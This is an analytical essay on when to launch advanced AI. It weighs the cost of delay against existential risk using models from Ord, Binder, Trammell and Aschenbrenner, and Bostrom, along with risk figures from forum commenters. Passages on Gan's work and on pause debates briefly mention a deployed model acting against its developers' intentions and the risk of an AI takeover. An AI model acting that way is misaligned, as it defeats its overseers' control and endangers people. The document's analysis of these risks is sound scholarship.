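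A delay reverses the signs because it inserts an extra year at today's level before the rest of the future begins. Each year of delay therefore reduces total value by v₁ − v₀ if humanity's end date is fixed, but adds v₀ if the end date also moves a year later.

These formulas are accurate for advancements only when value changes slowly, both now and at the end. Ord calculates that if value changes by less than 5 percent a year, the approximation for a one-year shift is within 5 percent. For delays, only the change near the end matters, because value stays at today's level throughout the inserted year. The formulas for delays therefore still work if AI would make life dramatically better within months of its arrival.

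Neither formula contains τ, so the length of the future makes no difference to the value of a shift. A shift changes the date of every future event, but it adds or removes value only at the two ends and leaves the value in between unchanged.

### A future with a plateau

Suppose a year of life as it is now is worth 1, and advanced AI would immediately raise humanity to a plateau where each year is worth 10. If humanity's end date is fixed, a one-year delay loses 9 units of value, because people spend one year at 1 instead of 10. If the end date also moves back by a year, the delay gains 1 unit. The table shows these amounts as shares of the future's total value. Its last column assumes a fixed end date and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe at launch.

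| Length of the plateau | Share lost, fixed end date | Share gained, moving end date | Break-even fall in a 10 percent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 9 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.08 percentage points |
| 1 million years | 9 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.00008 percentage points |
| 1 billion years | 9 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 0.00000008 percentage points |

If delaying progress by a year also postpones humanity's end by a year, no reduction in existential risk is needed to justify the delay, because the extra year makes up for what the delay loses. If the end date is fixed and humanity has a thousand years left, reducing the risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point is enough to justify a year's delay. For a future of a million years, the lifespan of a typical species, Ord finds that advancing progress by a year is about as valuable as improving humanity's chance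 of surviving the near future by one part in a million. He thinks the second is much easier to achieve.

If the climb to the plateau takes a century instead of happening suddenly, the delayed world is a little worse off in each of those hundred years, and with a fixed end date the shortfalls still add up to 9. After that, the two worlds are equally good, so only the people alive during the climb lose from the delay.

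A one-year delay loses a larger share of total value if value keeps growing instead of reaching a plateau. If people spread through space in every direction at a constant speed, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and value might grow in proportion. The final year would then make up four times as large a share of the total as it does on a plateau, so a one-year delay in a million-year future would lose about 4 parts in a million.

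Exponential growth is the important exception. If value grew by 2 percent a year until a fixed end date, a year's delay would make every later moment about 2 percent worse, so about 2 percent of the future's total value would be lost, however long the future lasted. Ord doubts that value could keep growing exponentially throughout a long future, given physical limits.

### Advancements and permanent speed-ups

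An advancement puts humanity ahead by a fixed number of years. Ord uses the term "speed-up" only for a permanent increase in the pace, which puts humanity further ahead over time. With a 1 percent speed-up, humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010.

If γ is the factor by which progress accelerates (1.01 in this example), the same future takes only τ/γ years to unfold. With a fixed end date, people spend the years they have saved at about the final level, so a small speed-up gains about

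(v₁ − m)(1 − 1/γ)τ

If the end date moves earlier as progress speeds up, humanity goes through every stage faster and ends sooner. This lowers the total value of the future by m(1 − 1/γ)τ, or just under 1 percent for a 1 percent speed-up.

The τ in these formulas makes speed-ups look far more important than advancements, but much less so when most of the future is a plateau, because the average value is then almost the same as the final value. Suppose the value of each year would rise steadily from 1 to 10 over a thousand years and then stay at 10. With a fixed end date, a 1 percent speed-up gains about 45 units, five times as much as a one-year advancement, whether the plateau lasts a million years or a billion. If the rise instead takes up the whole of a million-year future, the speed-up is worth about 5,000 one-year advancements.

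Ord thinks most apparent speed-ups are advancements, because they would have happened anyway. Farming greatly accelerated human progress, but people invented it independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers only made the faster pace begin somewhat earlier. The phonetic alphabet is a better candidate for a true speed-up, since it appeared only once.

AI might also make progress permanently faster, but delaying AI by a year would only postpone the faster pace. Suppose AI would make all progress ten times as fast. During the year's delay, people still make a year of ordinary progress, which would have taken about five weeks with AI. Once AI arrives, progress is as fast as it would have been without the delay, so humanity reaches every later milestone about eleven months late. A one-year delay of AI therefore resembles a delay of the whole trajectory by slightly less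 than a year.

That changes if the delay never ends. In the thousand-year climb, AI that made progress ten times as fast would save 900 years, and giving it up forever would lose about 4,050 units of value. A 1 in 450 chance that a one-year pause becomes permanent would then double the pause's expected loss, so opponents of a pause have good reason to ask how it would end. Still, 4,050 units is 0.04 percent of the value of a million-year future, so an accidental permanent ban would do much less harm than extinction.

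A one-year pause in AI also differs from Ord's delay, which postpones everything together. During the pause, other research and politics would continue, and other dangers would keep growing. The world might therefore handle AI better or worse when it arrives a year later.

### The argument that progress reaches a plateau

Philosophers and AI researchers had used the idea of a plateau before Ord to argue that the speed of progress hardly matters in the long run. Paul Christiano, who proposed the rule of thumb that each year of delay means a loss of one part in 10 billion, made this case in 2014. He accepted that faster progress greatly helps people over the next century or more, but argued that growth must eventually slow and that people in the distant future will live in a world where almost everything worth discovering is already known. In his example, replacing the world of 1800 with the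 world of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century much more pleasant, and then the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner.

The physical part of this argument is hard to dispute. Growth of 2 percent a year for 10,000 years would multiply the world economy by about 10^86. Our galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support more than 10^16 economies the size of today's. 10,000 years is only 1 percent of the lifespan of a typical species.

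One reader replied to Christiano that an advancement replaces a year of twenty-first-century life with an extra year on the plateau, which might be enormously valuable. This is the fixed-end case of Ord's formula. Christiano answered that the gain is still a very small fraction of the future's value, so slightly raising the probability of a long future matters more.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead had made a similar numerical comparison in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Beckstead gives humanity at least a 1 percent chance of lasting a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1 percent chance of lasting 100 trillion, which implies an expected future of at least 10 billion years. Cutting extinction risk by one in a million then adds 10,000 expected years of civilisation, while the present generation could speed up progress by a few decades at most.

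The result depends on these probabilities, which are guesses. If the expected future were only 10 million years long, the same cut in risk would add ten years, and bringing progress forward by a few decades could be worth more. But Beckstead's conclusion would still hold for a future of that length if safety work can reduce the risk by one in 10,000.

Ord has replied to the plateau argument that the plateau could be immensely high. If people eventually live on billions of billions of worlds, one more year of that civilisation is worth a great deal. He is right about the absolute amount: if the plateau in the earlier example is 10 billion instead of 10, the fixed-end loss from a year's delay is almost 10 billion years of present-day value instead of 9. But as a share of a million-year future, the loss only rises from 0.9 to 1 part in a million, because the plateau's height largely cancels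 out, like the number of stars in Bostrom's estimate.

Christiano's argument therefore holds for comparisons between delay and existential risk. Its conclusion is only that reducing risk is more important than hurrying, which leaves open whether hurrying does any good.

Beckstead also distinguishes speeding up development from changing its direction. Without Thomas Edison, someone else would have invented the light bulb a little later. The rise of Christianity and the wording of the American constitution could easily have turned out differently, and they still influence how people live. If people used a year's delay to give AI slightly better values, and those values lasted, every later year would be better. On the million-year plateau, an improvement of one part in a million would make up for the lost year.

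In the online discussion of Ord's chapter, the philosopher William MacAskill gives a reason to take such small improvements seriously. He argues that humanity will probably either die out within a thousand years or last for billions, so changes to its lifespan tend to be drastic. But the average value of the future could be anywhere from the worst possible to the best, so people may be able to change it by any amount, large or small.

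### Whether progress also brings the end closer

In the 2024 essay, Ord concludes from the two formulas that advancing all progress by a year could make the future worse if it also brings forward humanity's end, even though historians have shown that progress makes lives longer, freer and richer. Progress doesn't change when an asteroid hits, a supervolcano erupts or the sun dies, but nuclear war, resource exhaustion and the decay of a civilisation under its own bureaucracy would come sooner if everything else did. Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't calling progress bad.

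Ord suspects that economists overlooked the problem because their models often run forever. In an endless future, each year can take its improvement from the next, and there is no final year to bear the loss. He finds this uncomfortably similar to a Ponzi scheme. Pure time preference also hides the problem, because a planner who cares little about distant people will give little weight to humanity ending a year earlier. The case for progress then depends on taking from later generations, which its supporters don't usually intend.

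Advancing progress may still be worthwhile because the possible gain and loss are not equally large. An advancement gains v₁ − v₀ if the end date is fixed and loses only v₀ if it moves. If q is the probability that the date is fixed, the expected gain per year is q × v₁ − v₀, which is positive when q is greater than v₀/v₁. In Ord's example, final years are ten times as good as present ones, so q needs to be more than 10 percent. If they are a thousand times as good, q needs to be more than 0.1 percent.

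People who expect AI to transform human life should therefore usually count a delay as a small loss, even if they think humanity will probably destroy itself. This assumes that today's value, v₀, is positive. Someone who thinks the suffering of farmed animals outweighs all the good in human lives would put v₀ below zero. An extra year like the present would then be harmful, so delay would be bad in both cases.

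A published reply, *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, also favours betting on progress. It argues that a civilisation that destroys itself probably governed itself badly, concentrated power in few hands and never spread far into space. It would therefore have created less value than one that survived until an outside event ended it (a "fixed-end" future). Fixed-end futures thus hold most of the value, and faster progress improves them. The reply acknowledges that slowing down would be better if self-destruction were 15 times as likely as a fixed end but fixed-end futures were only ten times as valuable.

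The reply is right to give fixed-end futures extra weight, but it compares the total values of futures, which don't determine how much an advancement adds. If an advancement also brings the end forward by a year, it removes one year at today's level, however good or bad that future would have been. If self-destruction is 15 times as likely as a fixed end, advancing progress is worthwhile when the final years of a fixed-end future are more than 16 times as good as the present. Many people who expect a great deal from AI would accept that they will be.

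Another objection is that the effects of anything people do now will fade within a few centuries, so no action today can shift the end of humanity by a year. Ord answers that how well people live in the year 3000 will depend mostly on the knowledge, wealth and institutions they have built by then, not on the date. If all of these are a year ahead, it's hard to see what would cancel the lead. This answer is convincing if everything shifts at once, but weaker for a single invention, because slower progress elsewhere may hold back whatever depends on that invention.

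Several readers pointed out that nobody can advance everything at once, and that a society that stops progressing may start to decline. Ord accepts that progress may be better than stagnation. He recommends looking at differential progress, or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. If advancing everything is harmful but advancing moral and political progress is good, then advancing the rest must be worse than advancing everything. In that case it might be right to delay some technology, economic growth and science.

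Delaying AI while safety research continues is an example of differential progress, and its effect on risk could easily outweigh the effects of timing. As a rough illustration, Beckstead supposes that getting through the next century one year faster would lower the chance of extinction by one in 100 million, because there would be less time for a nuclear war to happen. If the expected future is 10 billion years long, that reduction is worth 100 years of civilisation. Beckstead accepts that someone else might find an equally large effect in the opposite direction, but doubts that the two would cancel out.

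## When waiting carries its own existential risk

Beckstead's figure of one in 100 million was only an illustration, and the danger of an extra year may be far greater. If the yearly hazard is 0.1 percent, as in the earlier example, the expected loss from that hazard during a year's delay is about five million times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach in the same year. Such a hazard might come from nuclear war or engineered pandemics. For someone who doesn't discount future welfare, the greatest harm from delay may therefore be the chance of a different catastrophe during the wait.

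### State risk and step risk

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes two kinds of danger. A state risk grows the longer people stay in a vulnerable condition, such as a world with large nuclear arsenals. If the chance of a ruinous war is 0.1 percent a year, it is about 1 percent over ten years and nearly 10 percent over a century. People face a step risk, which other authors call a transition risk, once, when they make a particular transition. For example, launching the first superintelligent AI, a system far more capable than people at almost everything, might carry a 5 percent chance of catastrophe whether it happens this year or in ten years.

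*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that waiting gives researchers time to lower the step risk of AI, meaning the one-time risk of creating it, while state risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes keep accumulating. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might reduce those state risks, for example by building defences against them.

Gan (2026) explains in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that AI can also pose a state risk of its own. A model in use may act against its developers' intentions, and it has more chances to do so the longer it runs. Training a stronger model poses a step risk, because nobody yet knows the new model's properties. If developers spread the same advances over more months, they face the same step risks and add months of state risk. A slower pace reduces the danger only if researchers use the extra time to make the models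 safer.

### When to stop waiting

In 2021, Damon Binder derived a condition for how long a planner should wait before launching AI, and Gan uses a version of it. Let h be the yearly background hazard and p the probability that launching AI now would end in catastrophe. Binder assumes that a safe AI would end all other existential risks and that the planner only wants to maximise the chance of reaching safe AI.

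If h is constant, humanity survives a wait of t years with probability e^(−ht). The chance that everything goes well is then

e^(−ht) × (1 − p)

During one more short period of waiting, safety research lowers p, which raises the second factor. The background hazard lowers the first. If d is the yearly fall in p, the two effects cancel when

d = h(1 − p)

This is the earlier break-even formula with the background hazard as the only cost of delay.

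Now suppose that safety research removes a fraction f of the remaining risk each year, so that d = f × p. The launch condition becomes

f × p/(1 − p) = h

At the best time to launch, the proportional rate at which launch risk p falls, f, multiplied by the odds of catastrophe, p/(1 − p), equals the background hazard, h. The highest risk at which the planner should launch is therefore h/(h + f). The table assumes that launch risk is 10 percent today, which gives an immediate launch a 90 percent chance of success, and that it falls at a rate of 10 percent a year.

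| Yearly background hazard | Launch when the AI risk reaches | Length of the wait | Chance that all goes well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 0.1 percent | 46 years | 99.4 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 23 years | 96.7 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 4.8 percent | 7 years | 91.8 percent |
| 1 percent | 9.1 percent | 1 year | just over 90 percent |

With a hazard of 0.1 percent, slower research lengthens the optimal wait, even though the planner accepts a higher risk at launch. If the AI risk falls by 2 percent a year, the planner waits 37 years and launches with a risk of 4.8 percent. If it falls by 50 percent a year, the planner waits eight years and launches with a risk of 0.2 percent.

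Individual governments and companies may be less patient than humanity as a whole, because they can perish in disasters that humanity would survive. A government that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction would launch AI once the launch risk fell to 9 percent, while humanity, facing a 0.1 percent yearly chance, would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1 percent. Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique that cuts the launch risk from 12 to 8 percent could increase the overall danger, because the government would launch immediately when it might otherwise have waited until a more careful developer was ready.

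The condition only compares launching now with launching slightly later, so it can mislead when progress is uneven. Suppose researchers make no progress for five years and then make a discovery that cuts AI risk from 10 to 2 percent. The condition implies that launching today is best, but waiting five years would add only about half a percentage point of background risk while reducing AI risk by eight points.

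If the background hazard never falls, it is also right to launch eventually, however dangerous the AI remains, because something else would otherwise be certain to destroy humanity. This conclusion depends on the assumption that people can't reduce the hazard without superintelligent AI.

### How growth could make the world safer

Technology and wealth both affect the background risk of existential catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) ask in *Existential Risk and Growth* whether faster progress raises or lowers the total chance of such a catastrophe across the whole future.

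In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is, and civilisation has to pass through every level. The danger at each level is its yearly hazard multiplied by the years people spend there. Faster progress reduces the total danger by shortening the time at each level, even if it brings a more dangerous decade forward. Stagnation is the worst choice, because any constant hazard is eventually fatal. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. People might be safer at first, but they would then have to live through the nuclear stand-offs of the twentieth century again.

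Speed helps only if advanced technology eventually makes the world very safe. Otherwise catastrophe is certain at any pace. In a second model, wealth provides a reason to expect safety. A planner decides what share x of potential output to consume and gives up the rest to reduce danger. The hazard is proportional to

A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology, α measures how much more dangerous each advance makes the world, and β measures how well sacrifices of consumption reduce the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, which means people could lower the hazard by keeping consumption constant and devoting all further growth to safety.

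While people are poor, the planner devotes all output to consumption, and the hazard rises with technology. Once they are rich enough to value safety above extra consumption, as in Jones's models, the planner spends a growing share on safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar path for inequality. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that in Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the model, faster growth makes each year more dangerous but reduces the number of dangerous years.

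Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the curvature of utility, η, is above 1. If η is below 1, the yearly existential risk settles at a constant positive level. If η is exactly 1, the risk shrinks in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep the sum of the yearly risks finite.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example with η at 1.5, growth of 2 percent a year and a present hazard of 0.1 percent. The hazard rises to a little under 0.2 percent in about 25 years and then declines, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Suddenly advancing all technology by ten years would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, holding technology still for a year would lower it by about 0.065 points, so even a small improvement in safety would make up for the delay. After the peak, the hazard declines slowly, eventually halving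 about every 170 years, so most of the 35 percent risk lies beyond the next few decades.

### When speed itself is dangerous

Those results concern dangers that come from having a technology. When the danger comes from developing it, the effect of a faster pace depends on how the yearly hazard changes with that pace. If the yearly hazard is proportional to the pace raised to a power ζ, doubling the pace multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ and halves the number of years, so the total hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1).

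If ζ is 1, each experiment carries the same risk however many run at once, so speed doesn't change the total risk. Jones's models of AI risk work this way. If ζ is 2, perhaps because rushed teams skip their checks, doubling the pace doubles the total risk. If ζ is one half, doubling the pace cuts the total risk by about 30 percent.

A careful planner responds to a faster pace by spending more on safety, which can reverse the effect. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, once the planner has started to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as ζ is below

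1 + β/(η − 1)

With β at 2 and η at 1.5, this limit is 5. That looks generous, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that it relies on safety measures that protect against every experiment at once. Testing wastewater for new viruses does this because one programme covers any number of laboratories, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

The revised version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), looks for the growth rate that minimizes total risk and finds that it is typically positive and "may easily be high". In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, the paper explains that the safest rate is finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of growth, but always above zero if there is any state risk.

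The safest pace can be much slower than the present one, as a rough example shows. Suppose developing advanced AI would take ten years at the present pace, with a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a 10 percent risk from the development itself, and ζ equal to 2. The total risk is about 11 percent. At half the pace, the development risk falls to 5 percent and the background risk rises to 2 percent, for a total of about 7 percent. The total is smallest at about a third of the present pace, where each risk is a little over 3 percent. At a tenth of the present pace, the total is about 11 percent again.

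In the example, the safest pace is above zero, but taking about 32 years instead of ten removes nearly half of the danger. 2PM, a business publication, therefore goes much too far when it concludes from the paper that slowing down does not reduce long-term risk.

### What breaks the result

Like Ord's model, these models shift every technology together, not AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show why this matters with a case in which safeguards improve with time, however fast the dangerous technology advances. If danger grows in proportion to t^k, where t is time, and safeguards divide it by t^2, the yearly risks add up to a finite total when k is below 1. If speeding up the technology raises k above 1, catastrophe becomes certain. AI safety research may be partly like those safeguards, if some of it needs years of experience with real systems. In that case, accelerating AI alone could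 be disastrous even though accelerating everything would be safe.

The result can also fail under bad policy, because the wealth effect works only if somebody spends the wealth on safety. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, Carl Shulman objected that countries, however rich, spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest. Growiec and Prettner also note that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that poor policy can weaken or reverse their result, but argue that the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting.

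Such a failure is easy to imagine with AI, because laboratories are racing one another and superintelligent AI might arrive before greater wealth has made anyone more careful. The theory is a good argument against permanently halting all technological progress, but a much weaker one against delaying the most dangerous technology by a few years.

### How much risk people would trade for a year

Few people have said how much existential risk they would accept to avoid a one-year delay in AI. Several did in the comments on *Winning the power to lose* (Katja Grace, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post argues that supporters and opponents of faster AI are mostly on the same side, because everyone gains from a good future and from staying alive. Matthew Barnett, who favours acceleration, replied that the two sides also disagree about values, such as how bad it is to delay medicine that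 would have saved people's ageing parents.

Logan Riggs reasoned that about 1 percent of people die each year, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than 1 percentage point. Michael Dickens pointed out that this calculation leaves out people not yet born.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt would accept about 0.1 percent existential risk to avoid a year of delay. If deaths during the wait were the only harm, Greenblatt would accept just 0.002 percent. The first figure is 50 times the second, so on this view almost all the harm of waiting comes from outside shocks.

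Greenblatt did not show a full calculation for either figure, but gave most of the parts in the comments. The 0.1 percent figure applies if the American government is already taking strong action against AI risk and holding development back for years. Greenblatt guessed that a war, pandemic or similar shock has about a 1 percent chance each year of disrupting this arrangement, after which someone might develop AI under worse supervision. To produce the 0.1 percent figure, an average shock would have to add 10 percentage points to the risk from AI. That would happen if, for example, one shock in three led to worse supervision, and worse supervision raised the risk by 30 points.

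Greenblatt derives the 0.002 percent from a yearly death rate of about 0.7 percent. If an existential catastrophe were no worse than the death of everyone now alive, avoiding one year's deaths would justify about a 0.7 percent risk of catastrophe. Greenblatt's figure is 350 times smaller, which implies that losing humanity's whole future is about 350 times as bad as losing the present population. A strict impersonal view would make the ratio far larger, but Greenblatt kept it this low by giving some weight to common-sense ethics.

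| Commenter | Acceptable existential risk for each year of delay avoided | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 0.002 percent | Deaths during the wait, with great weight on the future |
| Oliver Habryka | 0.01 percent | What societies would endorse |
| Greenblatt | 0.1 percent | Outside shocks included |
| Barnett | nearer 1 percent than 0.1 | What people's spending and choices reveal |
| Riggs | 1 percent | Deaths during the wait, living people only |

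Habryka doubted that any government would knowingly accept a 0.1 percent chance of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner, but agreed that the figure made sense once Greenblatt explained that it included outside shocks. Barnett argued that societies spend heavily on health care and very little on preventing extinction, and that high public debt and falling birth rates also suggest little concern for the distant future. Greenblatt replied that societies spend even less on research into ageing. Barnett answered that much ordinary medicine effectively treats ageing, which Greenblatt largely accepted.

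People's spending is poor evidence here, because hardly anyone has knowingly faced this choice. The disagreement about facts may matter more than the disagreement about values. Barnett put the chance that AI directly causes extinction within 30 years at about 4 percent, and doubted that a pause would lower it much, since safety researchers learn from deploying real systems. Greenblatt thought that a well-timed two-year pause could cut the risk of an AI takeover by a third or a half. Halving a 4 percent risk would lower it by two percentage points, enough to offset two years of delay even at Barnett's rate of 1 percent a year. At Greenblatt's rate of 0.1 percent, the pause would only have to remove a twentieth of the risk.

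### If the danger never ends

Greenblatt's figures, like Bostrom's, give great weight to a long future. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is very high cannot assume such a future. In his simplest model, every century has the same value and the same risk. If the risk is 20 percent, humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, a 64 percent chance of surviving both this century and the next, and so on. These probabilities add up to an expected future of four centuries. Eliminating this century's risk raises the total to five.

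If the existential risk is ρ per century, the expected future is (1 − ρ)/ρ centuries. Making this century safe raises that to 1/ρ, a gain of one century whatever the level of risk. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds 0.01/ρ centuries, which is five years at a 20 percent risk and 50 years at 2 percent. This is why, as Harris's *Summary* of Thorstad's work reports, the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower.

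Thorstad's argument also weakens the case for hurrying. If AI leaves the background risk unchanged, this is Ord's fixed-end case, and a year's delay loses only the difference in value between a year with AI and an ordinary year. Suppose a year with AI is worth ten ordinary years, and the risk of catastrophe stays at 20 percent per century forever. The future after AI arrives is then worth about 4,500 ordinary years, and a year's delay loses nine of them, or 0.2 percent. If AI would instead end the risk and make a million-year future possible, a year's delay still loses about 0.2 percent of the future's value, because that is the yearly chance of catastrophe before AI arrives. But the absolute loss is then more than 22,000 ordinary years.

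The usual reply to Thorstad is that the present may be a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which risk falls to a very low level. Suppose this century carries a 20 percent risk and each later one only 0.01 percent. If humanity survives this century, it can expect about 10,000 more, so removing this century's risk is worth about 2,000 centuries, instead of the one it would be worth if risk stayed at 20 percent. But if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the same safety gain is worth only about 270, because humanity probably won't survive the other nine.

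Thorstad doubts the reasons for expecting existential risk to fall. Settling other planets, for example, would not protect people from every danger they create. Thorstad also criticised the growth model in an early draft by Aschenbrenner, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current version avoids the problem. Their model shows how risk could fall, but only if a planner responds sensibly to it. Many supporters of faster AI instead expect superintelligence to end the dangerous period. Anyone who relies on this expectation has to count the failure of that AI as an unusually large loss.

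### How likely other catastrophes are

A year's delay reduces the expected value of a very long, undiscounted future by 0.1 to 0.5 percent only if the chance of catastrophe before AI arrives is about 0.1 to 0.5 percent a year. At that rate, the risk over a century from causes other than the delayed AI would be about 10 to 39 percent.

Natural disasters add almost nothing to the existential risk of waiting. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a 2019 estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year. The estimate is based on the record of past catastrophes and on how long other mammal species have lasted, which makes it by far the best-supported number in this field.

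The best-known estimates for dangers that people create are still those in Ord's 2020 book. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. He estimates 1 in 30 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers, and 1 in 50 for other human-made risks. The last column of the table gives the break-even reduction for an AI with a 10 percent launch risk.

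| Dangers included | Risk per century | Risk per year | Break-even fall in a 10 percent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters (Ord) | 0.01 percent | 0.0001 percent | 0.00009 percentage points |
| Also nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics (Ord) | 0.3 percent | 0.003 percent | 0.003 percentage points |
| Everything except AI (Ord) | 9 percent | 0.09 percent | 0.08 percentage points |
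| Stern's assumed extinction rate | 9.5 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.09 percentage points |
| Hazard needed for a cost of 0.5 percent | 39 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.45 percentage points |

Ord's total nearly matches Stern's rate, but this agreement is weak evidence. Stern's figure was only an assumption, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the present hazard in their example to match it. Ord's numbers are personal judgments, and he warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low. More than a third of the non-AI total comes from dangers nobody has yet identified.

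Experts disagree even about identified dangers. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median specialist put the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100 at 1 percent. The median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record of predicting world events, put it at 0.01 percent. Since no such extinction has occurred, there are no past cases to count that could settle the disagreement.

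*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* compares Ord's figures with a guess that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers this chance by about 1 percentage point. With a 50 percent launch risk and Ord's full non-AI total, waiting breaks even if each year of research lowers the risk by only about 0.05 points, and the assumed reduction is about 20 times that. The paper finds that the strongest argument for hurrying is that other new technologies, such as synthetic biology, might soon allow small groups to cause a global catastrophe. But AI may also help those groups, and a pause that slowed them down would reduce the background risk during the wait.

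## Bostrom's 2026 calculation for people alive today

Greenblatt attributed most of the harm of waiting to wars and pandemics, and very little to ordinary deaths. Ordinary deaths matter far more on a person-affecting view. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates which launch date would be best for people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day.

Several writers have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient faces a small risk of death each day and can expect to live a few more months. The operation may kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many healthy years. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon and risk dying first, much as people could wait for safety research to make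 AI less dangerous.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom's first model compares launching immediately with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is the world's life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30. With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine would cure ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

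(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent. The break-even risk rises to 98.6 percent if life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, and to 99.7 percent if it is ten times as good.

At the 97 percent threshold, everyone faces a 97 percent chance of immediate death and a 3 percent chance of 1,400 more years, which averages to the 40 years they would have had anyway. Launching at such a risk may still be unwise, because waiting might be much better than either option. The calculation also values a year of life a thousand years from now the same as next year. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading, though the paper lists these thresholds under the title "Acceptable AI-risk".

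The break-even risk is much lower if failure could be worse than death. Some commenters feared that a few powerful people might control the AI and keep everyone else in servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as the years after success would be good, the break-even risk would fall to about 49 percent.

### How long to wait

The second model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. It has four quantities:

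- m₀, the yearly death rate before the launch, set at 1/40, or 2.5 percent;
- m₁, the yearly death rate after a successful launch, set at 1/1,400;
- p₀, the chance that a launch today would kill everyone;
- r, the continuous rate at which safety research reduces that chance.

If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. After t years, the remaining risk is p₀ × e^(−rt), and the average person has an e^(−m₀t) chance of still being alive. Expected years of life are therefore

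(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first part counts the years people live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The total is highest when

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If this is negative, the best choice is to launch immediately.

With 10 percent yearly safety progress and an initial risk of 20 percent, the best wait is about 0.7 years, or eight months. With an initial risk of 50 percent, it is about 9.4 years. In both cases, people launch when the remaining risk has fallen to the same level:

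p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r) ≈ 19 percent

Waiting one more year when the risk is p raises the chance of success by about r × p. People also live an ordinary year, worth a fraction m₁ of the 1,400-year prize. But a fraction m₀ of people die during that year and lose a 1 − p chance of the prize. These gains and losses balance when the risk is 19 percent, whatever the initial risk was. The condition resembles Binder's, with individual deaths in place of human extinction.

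When the initial risk is 50 percent, launching immediately gives people an average of 700 more years of life, while waiting 9.4 years gives them about 910, even though 21 percent die before the launch.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Wait from 5 percent | Wait from 20 percent | Wait from 50 percent | Wait from 80 percent | Risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 69 percent |
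| 10 percent | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19 percent |
| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3 percent |
| 90 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1 percent |

When safety progress is slow, launching early is often better because waiting reduces the risk so little. Very fast progress makes any wait short. The longest waits occur when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. Bostrom's published figure for one such case, with an initial risk of 95 percent and 1 percent yearly progress, is wrong. He gives the best wait as 14.3 years, but a reader who reran the model found that it is 31.4 years.

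### A death rate that is too high for the next decade

A constant death rate of 2.5 percent gives the right average lifespan but exaggerates how many people die during a short wait. Only about 0.75 percent of people die each year. Most people now alive will die several decades from now, but the constant rate makes a 10-year-old and a 90-year-old equally likely to die next year.

The death rate Bostrom uses makes the initial harm from waiting look about three times as large as it is. If the risk from AI is 10 percent, a one-year delay must lower that risk by 2.2 percentage points to break even at that death rate, but by only 0.6 points at the actual rate.

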